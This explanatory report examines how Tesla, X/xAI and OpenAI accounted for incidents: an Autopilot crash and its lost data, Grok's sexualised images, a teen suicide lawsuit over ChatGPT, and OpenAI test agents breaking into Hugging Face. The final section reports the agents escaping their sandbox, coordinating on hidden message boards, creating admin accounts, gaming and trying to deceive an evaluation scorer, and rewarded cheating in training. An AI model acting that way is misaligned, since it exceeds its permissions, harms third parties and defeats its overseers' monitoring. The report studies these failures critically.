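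Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and Angulo followed in 2022. According to the court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), when the plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023, Tesla gave them video from the forward-facing camera and some logs but said it could not find a snapshot. It had searched its index for the identification numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no more data.

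That summer the plaintiffs' lawyers got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to check its contents. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that he would do the same if he wanted to destroy evidence. The two sides agreed to let him work from a copy instead. In October 2024, he found the snapshot data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

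### Mistake or concealment?

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of steering the police away from the snapshot, and of deliberately trying to delete it from its servers and overwrite the car's copy. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and the episode a "ridiculous perfect storm". He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the snapshot, because it showed that McGee had had time to react.

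In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom sided mostly with Tesla. She found that the company had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld evidence or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs had asked her to decide the case in their favour without a trial, which requires very strong proof of bad faith, so her refusal does not clear Tesla of all suspicion. She noted that the plaintiffs now had the data, three months before trial, and ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering it.

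The plaintiffs' strongest evidence was testimony from a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla also missed the snapshot at the service centre, in its server search and during the joint inspection of the computers in 2024. One mistake could explain two of these failures, because if Tesla believed the car had never sent the file, it had less reason to look hard for it later. That mistake does not explain the technician's false account of the service centre visit. The evidence is consistent with carelessness, but Tesla had little incentive to be more careful, because McGee's confession remained the main account of the crash while the snapshot was missing.

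### What the snapshot showed

The hacker used the data to make a video of the car's final moments. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs argued that separate log data, which Tesla had also produced late, showed the car's radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

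At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so it travels 170 feet in less than two seconds. Braking hard at 0.8 g, the car would have needed about 160 feet to stop, so it might just have avoided the crash if it had braked the instant it detected the vehicle. Even braking later would have reduced the force of the impact. An alarm at 170 feet would have helped less, since McGee needed time to look up and react. If the radar's detection distance of 350 feet is right, the car had nearly four seconds.

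Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 could brake automatically for an object outside its lane and off the road, and that in tests none of the most advanced models could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. One of the plaintiffs' own experts stopped short of saying that the emergency brakes should have worked. Both sides could use the snapshot, which confirmed that an attentive driver could have stopped but also showed that the car had registered the danger without warning anyone.

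### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed its share of this, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee does not have to pay the other $86 million because he had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

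Tesla still called McGee "solely at fault" after the verdict, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. Its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), filed that August, asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla called the data dispute a "sideshow" that had led jurors to believe in a cover-up, even though Bloom had rejected that accusation. Tesla has a point, because its handling of the data years later could not have caused the crash. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict".

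Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also backed Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending that August.

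The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of another driver killed while using Autopilot seek punitive damages. Tesla also argues that state law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes, which would cut the total to about $170 million. It had earlier based a similar argument on a pre-trial agreement with the plaintiffs, who read it differently, according to Michigan Public (2025).

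Electrek's article also wrongly attributes to the trial judge an October 2025 ruling that sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Michael Robinson, a Florida state judge, issued that ruling in a different Tesla case, while the trial judge, Bloom, found only negligence.

### Was McGee a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had limited power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the reputation of the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which machines gave operators confusing information.

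The idea fits McGee only partly. He had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and an unobstructed view, and both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. He also understood that the car wouldn't stop for stop signs. It was reasonable to put most of the blame on him, and he could have been just as distracted in an ordinary car.

The idea better describes Tesla's claim that McGee was the only cause. McGee testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a parked car. Stempel (2025) reported that, partly because of that testimony, Bloom had ruled before the trial that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible. Tesla could also foresee his behaviour, since its own system had recorded 23 strikeouts, and it could have suspended his access to Autopilot. The usual test for blaming a user counts against McGee on prevention and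 against Tesla on foreseeability and control of the evidence, and the two people standing beside the Tahoe could not have changed what either of them did.

Tesla owed only its own share of the $129 million, so each percentage point of fault the jury assigned to McGee instead of Tesla reduced the amount the company owed by $1.29 million.

Drivers are sometimes the main cause. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding carries more weight than the same explanation from Tesla because the NTSB is an outside federal agency.

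### What 956 crashes showed about drivers' attention

Tesla portrayed McGee as an exceptionally reckless driver. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had looked for a wider pattern in an investigation it closed in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because there was too little data or Autopilot had been off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it left the road in slippery conditions.

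NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use". The system was easy to turn on and did much of the driving, which encouraged people to trust it, but its checks on their attention were weak. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part.

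These findings make it hard to treat McGee's inattention as a freak event, but they do not show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA studied crashes, so it could not count those Autopilot prevented. Tesla argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and a review of crashes cannot rule that out. The evidence that the name "Autopilot" confuses people is also weak. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

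In December 2023, before NHTSA closed the investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add more warnings through a software update. The update did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update.

Even NHTSA depended partly on Tesla's data. It found that Tesla mostly received crash data automatically when an airbag or similar device had gone off, which happens in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal could also stop the upload. There have therefore probably been more Autopilot crashes than Tesla knows about.

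### When only the company can read the record

In the Cruise case, NHTSA received the full video within a day and could see that the written report was incomplete. In Key Largo, the police had the computer with the best evidence but took it to Tesla to be read, so they relied on the company with the most to lose from the data to tell them what it contained. Tesla's answer was wrong, and nobody outside the company could show this until someone with unusual skills examined the computer. Tesla had kept the snapshot but told the court that it did not have it, so a duty to keep records would not have solved the problem by itself.

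McGee's confession made the gap easy to overlook. When a driver admits to looking at the floor, investigators have an adequate explanation for the crash and little reason to ask what the car had detected. The confession was true, and the jury largely agreed with it, but it could not show that the car had detected the Tahoe without sounding an alarm.

The plaintiffs were also lucky that the Highway Patrol had kept the computers and that nothing had overwritten the deleted file. The plaintiffs had been preparing to go to trial without the file, and turned down a confidential settlement for what they called "a lot of money." Fortune (2025) noted that most crash lawsuits against Tesla end in dismissal or a settlement. Courts therefore seldom test the company's account of its data in public. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not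 extract the data from a similar crash today.

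## Grok's images and the Raine lawsuit over ChatGPT

Chatbot companies have also blamed their users for incidents, though at different stages. When people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, the social network X blamed those users in its first official statement. After a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT died by suicide, OpenAI first described a weakness in its safeguards. Three months later, in court, it accused him of misusing the product.

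### X's response to the Grok images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has built it into X, which he also owns. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual positions, according to The Independent. But Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that people had already been using Grok's account on X to make sexually explicit fakes since summer 2025.

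Governments reacted before the company did. On January 2, 2026, Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating xAI's own policy. France called some of the content "clearly illegal". India's IT ministry ordered X the same day to remove unlawful material, according to the news report *Grok user making illegal content will suffer same consequence* (2026).

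Musk at first reposted generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. On January 3, he replied to a post that compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing, VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* recounts. He warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. According to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026), X's safety account repeated the warning and added that X removes such content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the authorities where necessary. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material) noted that this official response took nearly a week and included no apology for what Grok could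 do.

On January 9, X limited the feature to paying users, and on January 14 it added technical barriers to edits that undress people. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether. Also on January 14, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, and that it made images only when users asked.

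### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8, and classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised with the help of AI software. Applying that share to all the images gave an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

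CCDH examined only 0.4% of the images, but it chose them at random, so chance alone would move its overall estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction, or 1%. Its estimate that Grok had made 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it implies that CCDH found only about 101 in the sample. With so few cases, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could matter more than chance, particularly for the rare category. If software wrongly labelled one in a thousand of the other images as showing a sexualised child, it would add 20 false cases to the sample, unless somebody checked the flagged images by hand. Software can also miss real cases, and finding those would mean checking thousands of images it had not flagged.

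CCDH counted images of people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or with bodily fluids. It did not examine the users' requests or the original photos, or determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The three million images therefore include some that were probably harmless, such as Musk's own bikini picture. The total is not a count of illegal images, or of victims, since one person could appear in many images. It also leaves out anything people made with Grok but did not post on X.

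Other counts used different definitions and periods, but they are of a similar size.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | nine days | Sexualised images of women | at least 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of anyone | about 3 million | 273,000 |
| Figure cited by Common Sense Media | early January | Requests for suggestive or "nudifying" images | nearly 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |

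Musk's "literally zero" may not contradict CCDH's estimate of 23,338, because he was writing about naked children and CCDH also counted children in underwear or bikinis. But a reader who saw only his statement would not have expected an estimate in the tens of thousands to follow. He was also describing only what he knew, although his company had the images and the requests behind them and could have counted them much more accurately than any outsider.

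CCDH also checked whether X was removing images, as X's safety account had said it was. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, the image often remained available to anyone with its direct URL.

### Was it the users or the product?

X had a reasonable argument for holding users responsible. Grok made each image because somebody asked for it, and a person who requests a sexual picture of a child or an unwilling classmate deserves blame whatever the software allows. It is fair to treat that person like someone who uploads the same picture, and the threat of prosecution may deter people. We don't usually hold makers of photo-editing software responsible for every fake their customers produce.

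Grok differs from a pen or a photo editor in three ways. Making a convincing fake used to take some skill, or at least a visit to a specialised website, whereas Grok made one for anyone who typed a sentence. Grok also fulfilled requests that it was supposed to refuse under xAI's rules. Finally, when a user uploads an illegal picture, X only hosts it, but in this case Grok created the picture and published it from its own account.

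Users' motives are a poor explanation for millions of images appearing within days of a new feature, though they do explain why people wanted them. The CCDH estimate covers no period before the launch and ends a day before the first restriction, so it can't show how much the feature added or whether the restrictions worked. Still, the company could clearly act on the product as well as on its users, since it did so within 16 days of the launch. The misuse reported since the summer had given it reason to act sooner.

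The people in the pictures had even less control than the relatives whose data 23andMe lost through other customers' passwords, because many had never agreed to share anything with Grok. A warning to Grok's users could protect the people pictured only if every user heeded it.

Regulators also examined the product. In January 2026, Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened a formal investigation into X. California's attorney general opened another and demanded that xAI stop producing such images, and the European Commission began examining whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. These inquiries concerned the company's own duties, which X had not mentioned in its warnings to users, though opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law.

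In May 2026, xAI published *Reporting non-consensual intimate content*, which explains how people can ask the company to remove such images, whether real or AI-generated. This helps people who discover a fake of themselves, but victims must still find and report images that xAI's own software made.

### OpenAI's first account of the weakness in ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a California high school student, started using ChatGPT for homework and gradually began to confide in it. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. An OpenAI spokesperson offered sympathy and said the company was reviewing the lawsuit.

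The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that broke its safety rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that its automated filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

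This was unusually candid for a first report. OpenAI identified a specific weakness in its product, explained when it appeared, and did not criticise users. It also wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem, so it knew before that day, though it did not say when it found out. That matters to whether the harm was foreseeable, because a teenager who returns to a chatbot every day for months will have the kind of long conversation that OpenAI described.

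But OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general. It mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam, and did not concede that the weakness had contributed to his death.

### What each side says about the chats

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on November 25, 2025. It told the court that the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

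Adam's parents, by contrast, allege that in the same conversations ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, gave him information about methods and, by April, was helping him plan. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his own mentions of suicide. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, adds in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT kept the conversation going even as the number of flags on his account rose tenfold.

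Both sets of numbers can be right. A reply that recommends a suicide hotline may mention suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions could be among the 100 or more attempts to direct him to help. The totals also don't show the order of events. If most of the referrals came early and the harmful replies came late, the record would match the weakness OpenAI described in August, and the referrals would show that the safeguard often worked but not that it worked when he most needed it.

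Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI has pointed to, are relevant because suicide seldom has a single cause and nobody can know what would have happened without ChatGPT. But they do not decide the case, because a person already at risk may be more easily harmed by bad replies, and OpenAI had designed safeguards for people in that position.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argued that the family had quoted selectively and that the court needed the full picture. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, which protected Adam's privacy but also prevented the public from checking either account. By December 17, the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, leaving the court to decide what to make public.

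### Terms of use as a defence

OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. The terms forbid people to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI added that its help page tells users not to rely on the chatbot's answers without checking them, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family's side also raised OpenAI's changes to its written rules for the chatbot and Adam's last hours of conversation with it, according to Malik in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

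Terms of use are a good defence in some cases. If an adult spends days deliberately defeating a chatbot's safeguards, gets dangerous instructions and hurts someone, the developer could fairly argue that no safeguard is perfect and that the user knew he was breaking the rules. Terms of use also make it easier for a company to ban people who abuse its product.

The defence is weaker when the user is a distressed teenager. A clause forbidding a particular use helps show that the company foresaw it. The terms also do nothing to protect the user during the conversation, when the safeguards have to work. If OpenAI's system flagged the boy's messages, as his family alleges, the company could see danger signs that his parents could not. The user can then become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

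In August, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. That is an argument for caution, since some people might stop asking for help if they expected the police to come. But OpenAI had other ways to intervene. It introduced parental controls that September, and parents who use them now receive safety notifications about their teenagers.

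xAI could raise the same defence, since its *Terms of Service* ban "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities". A breach of those terms can justify closing a user's account, but it is much less useful to a court deciding whether the company should have released a feature that made the breach so easy.

### Why did OpenAI's account change?

New evidence explains part of the change between August and November. OpenAI was still reviewing the lawsuit when it published its first post. By November it had gone through the chat history and found the referrals and the references to earlier suicidal thoughts. However, it didn't need new evidence to cite its terms of use, which were already in effect in August.

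The two documents also had different purposes. In August OpenAI was reassuring worried users and parents that it understood the problem and was fixing it. In November it was answering a claim for damages, and a defendant that leaves out a possible defence may lose the right to use it later. A lawyer would therefore include the terms of use even if the company's engineers thought the long-conversation problem mattered more. The November answer is thus weaker evidence of what OpenAI believed had happened, although the company still said publicly that the teenager who died was partly at fault.

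OpenAI did not withdraw its earlier admission, and it kept working on the weakness. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced changes intended to help ChatGPT detect risk that builds up over time.

### Where the case stands

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (February 3, 2026), a judge coordinated the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared questions. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The judge also paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over, but the two sides still had to discuss any disputes over evidence they had already exchanged.

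The group of lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that day that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

If ChatGPT is legally a product, the families can win by proving that its design was defective, without also proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If courts agree, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. How courts classify ChatGPT could affect every chatbot developer, but it would not by itself decide what caused Adam's death.

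One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. If the allegations are true, the failure came several months after OpenAI had announced large improvements in how ChatGPT handled such conversations.

### How many users are in distress?

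The lawsuits could not show how many people were having conversations like Adam's. OpenAI gave the first indication on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI published only the percentage. It had claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the families' petition to coordinate their cases. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million the following February. 0.15% of those totals is about 1.05 million to 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI called these conversations "extremely rare", which is true as a share of all conversations but gives little sense of how many people have them.

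The estimate is uncertain because the signs are hard to detect. OpenAI explained that a system sensitive enough to find most of the dangerous conversations will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose 0.15% of users show these signs, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 0.23% of all users, and more than four in ten of those would be false alarms. OpenAI did not give its own error rates in the post, and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

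The figure also does not show that ChatGPT harmed a million people a week. Many people think about suicide, and some of them will mention it to a product with hundreds of millions of users. A sympathetic reply and a hotline number may have been useful to many of them.

To measure the scope of the safety problem, we would need to know how often ChatGPT answered these people badly. OpenAI reported that such failures had fallen by an estimated 65%, but did not report how common they had been before. They could have dropped from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also reported that its new model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI had chosen these conversations for being unusually hard, so we can't multiply the remaining 9% by a million users to estimate how many were answered badly.

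OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the estimate, which nobody outside the company could have produced because ChatGPT's conversations are private. Grok's images were public, so outsiders could sample them. The scope of the ChatGPT conversations became known only when OpenAI decided to measure it, and the public still has only the part of the results that OpenAI released.

### The states' lawsuits

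On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

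Some of the states also complain that ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to bypass. In its defence against the Raines, OpenAI had argued that Adam broke its rules by bypassing those guardrails. If that was easy to do, the states' argument is stronger and Adam's breach of the terms explains less of what happened.

The states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. A company's lawyers may conclude that candid first reports are risky because opponents can quote them in court. But OpenAI's August 2025 post also gave parents a useful warning about long conversations, three months before the company filed its defence.

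## OpenAI's changing account of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the day after it connected its agents to the attack. Over the next three months, the public learned that hundreds of agents had worked together, that their motive was different from the one first given, that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs, and that there had been other incidents. OpenAI's investigators supplied many of these facts. Others came from researchers the company had invited in, and some came from journalists and uninvited outsiders.

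The agents were attempting ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

| Date (2026) | Account | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An unknown AI agent system had reached some internal data and several credentials |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible and had been looking for test solutions |
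| July 28 | OpenAI | Agents had also used accounts at four other services, but OpenAI had found nothing else as severe or as large |
| July 29 | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research would examine the agents' behaviour |
| August 5 | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been exchanging messages since May and had breached OpenAI's own systems |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Staff had seen signs in late May and on June 27 |
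| August 26 | METR | About 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| September 4 | Reuters | Agents had taken over a German wiki in the spring |
| September 16 | OpenAI | Six further cases of concerning behaviour, and a new framework for disclosing them |
| September 25 | Further disclosure | Incidents involving government websites |
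| October 16 | Further disclosure | Four more incidents, two of them with a critical rating |
| November 16 | California's lawsuit | An allegation that the attack was foreseeable |

### From "the model" to 700 agents

OpenAI's first statement did not give the number of agents, and in places it referred simply to "the model". Hugging Face had given a better idea of the scale five days earlier, before anyone knew whose agents they were. It described many thousands of actions by a "swarm" and had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events.

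OpenAI already had some evidence that its agents were working together. In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that in the first hours of July 20 its responders disabled 311 file repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The report was written with hindsight, so the responders may not have understood what the messages meant that night. But OpenAI did not publicly mention the agents' message board until the Black Hat talk, 15 days after its first statement.

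An exact count took longer because METR at first had only about 285 transcripts. Each transcript covers one agent, so a count based on them could not have gone much above 285. OpenAI supplied a far more complete set in mid-August, which produced the figures of 1,200 and 700.

Missing evidence therefore explains why OpenAI did not publish the figure of 700 in July, but not why it gave no hint of scale, since saying that many agents had worked together would not have required a count.

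OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so probably no more than about 6% of them used the message board. But more than half of those that did joined the attack. METR put the share at over 90% among the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began.

The account of the damage also grew. By late August, OpenAI had established that agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that agents could also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The breach of those systems peaked on July 19, two days before the first statement, which mentioned the agents' movements inside OpenAI only as a step towards reaching the internet.

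One revision favoured OpenAI, because its earlier account had made its commercial products look more involved than they were. In July, the company had named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later, it explained that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. METR then found that this prototype accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents.

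### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI wrote that its models had broken in "to obtain test solutions" and that "all evidence" suggested a single-minded search for answers.

METR found a different main motive. Within hours of finding one another on July 8, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym, so they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face more than two days later, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

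The distinction affects what a developer should do next. Hiding the answers better would not have helped here, because the agents already had the answers and were trying to disguise how they got them. It might help if agents were breaking into other companies' systems to steal answers.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described the attack as an "elaborate cover up". That is fair as long as readers understand that the agents were mainly trying to fool automated systems, not people. METR found that the agents reasoned constantly about the automated scorer and often about automated security checks, but it found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human notice.

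OpenAI only partly adopted the new explanation. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day as METR's report, OpenAI still called looking up solutions "a primary driver" but acknowledged that in many cases, agents that had found the flag kept attacking days later because of what they expected from the scorer. Both explanations can be true of different agents, since hundreds took part and their reasoning varied. METR's ranking of the motives also relied on AI tools to classify the transcripts. Still, "all evidence" was a strong phrase for an investigation about a day old.

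OpenAI was more forthcoming about causes under its own control. Its first statement described the break-in as happening during a test with reduced safeguards. The Black Hat talk traced the behaviour back to May, but left some doubt about what the models were doing then. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, had to infer from a remark about rewards that the models were being trained, not just tested. The distinction matters because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward.

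In August OpenAI confirmed that the behaviour had begun in training and that training had rewarded some cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it.

Impossible tasks in the test contributed to the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Blaming the test alone would have been convenient for OpenAI but incomplete, and the company did not do so.

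### What OpenAI's staff had seen

The July 21 statement contained the sentence "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." It came directly after a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so readers would naturally have thought OpenAI had detected that attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems but did not yet connect the activity with Hugging Face. On July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

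The sentence is defensible if "this anomalous activity" meant only activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also corrected the impression itself. Its researchers explained at Black Hat that they had not realised the connection until they contacted Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

The first statement also left out three earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, but the staff on call advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the internal software they were using to communicate. OpenAI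 repaired the software, erased the messages and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. Agents were using a new message board by the following day, and the break-in began on July 11.

The public learned about the outage on August 5, and about the late-May observation and the June 27 alert on August 26. The omission of the outage is the hardest to attribute to missing evidence, because OpenAI had investigated it as a security incident 16 days before its first statement, and it involved the same evaluation and software as the attack. On July 21 the company had known about its role in the Hugging Face attack for only a day, so it may not yet have connected the two. That explanation is weaker for the July 28 update, which came a week later.

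As at Yahoo, part of the problem was that the information did not reach the right people. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although responders had described a board in June. That makes deliberate concealment in July less likely, at least for the early signs. But the June description also means that OpenAI had the information it needed to stop the tests two weeks before the break-in.

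OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which comes close to admitting fault.

OpenAI had a system that checks models' chain of thought for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these evaluations. The company later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

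### Was the break-in a one-off?

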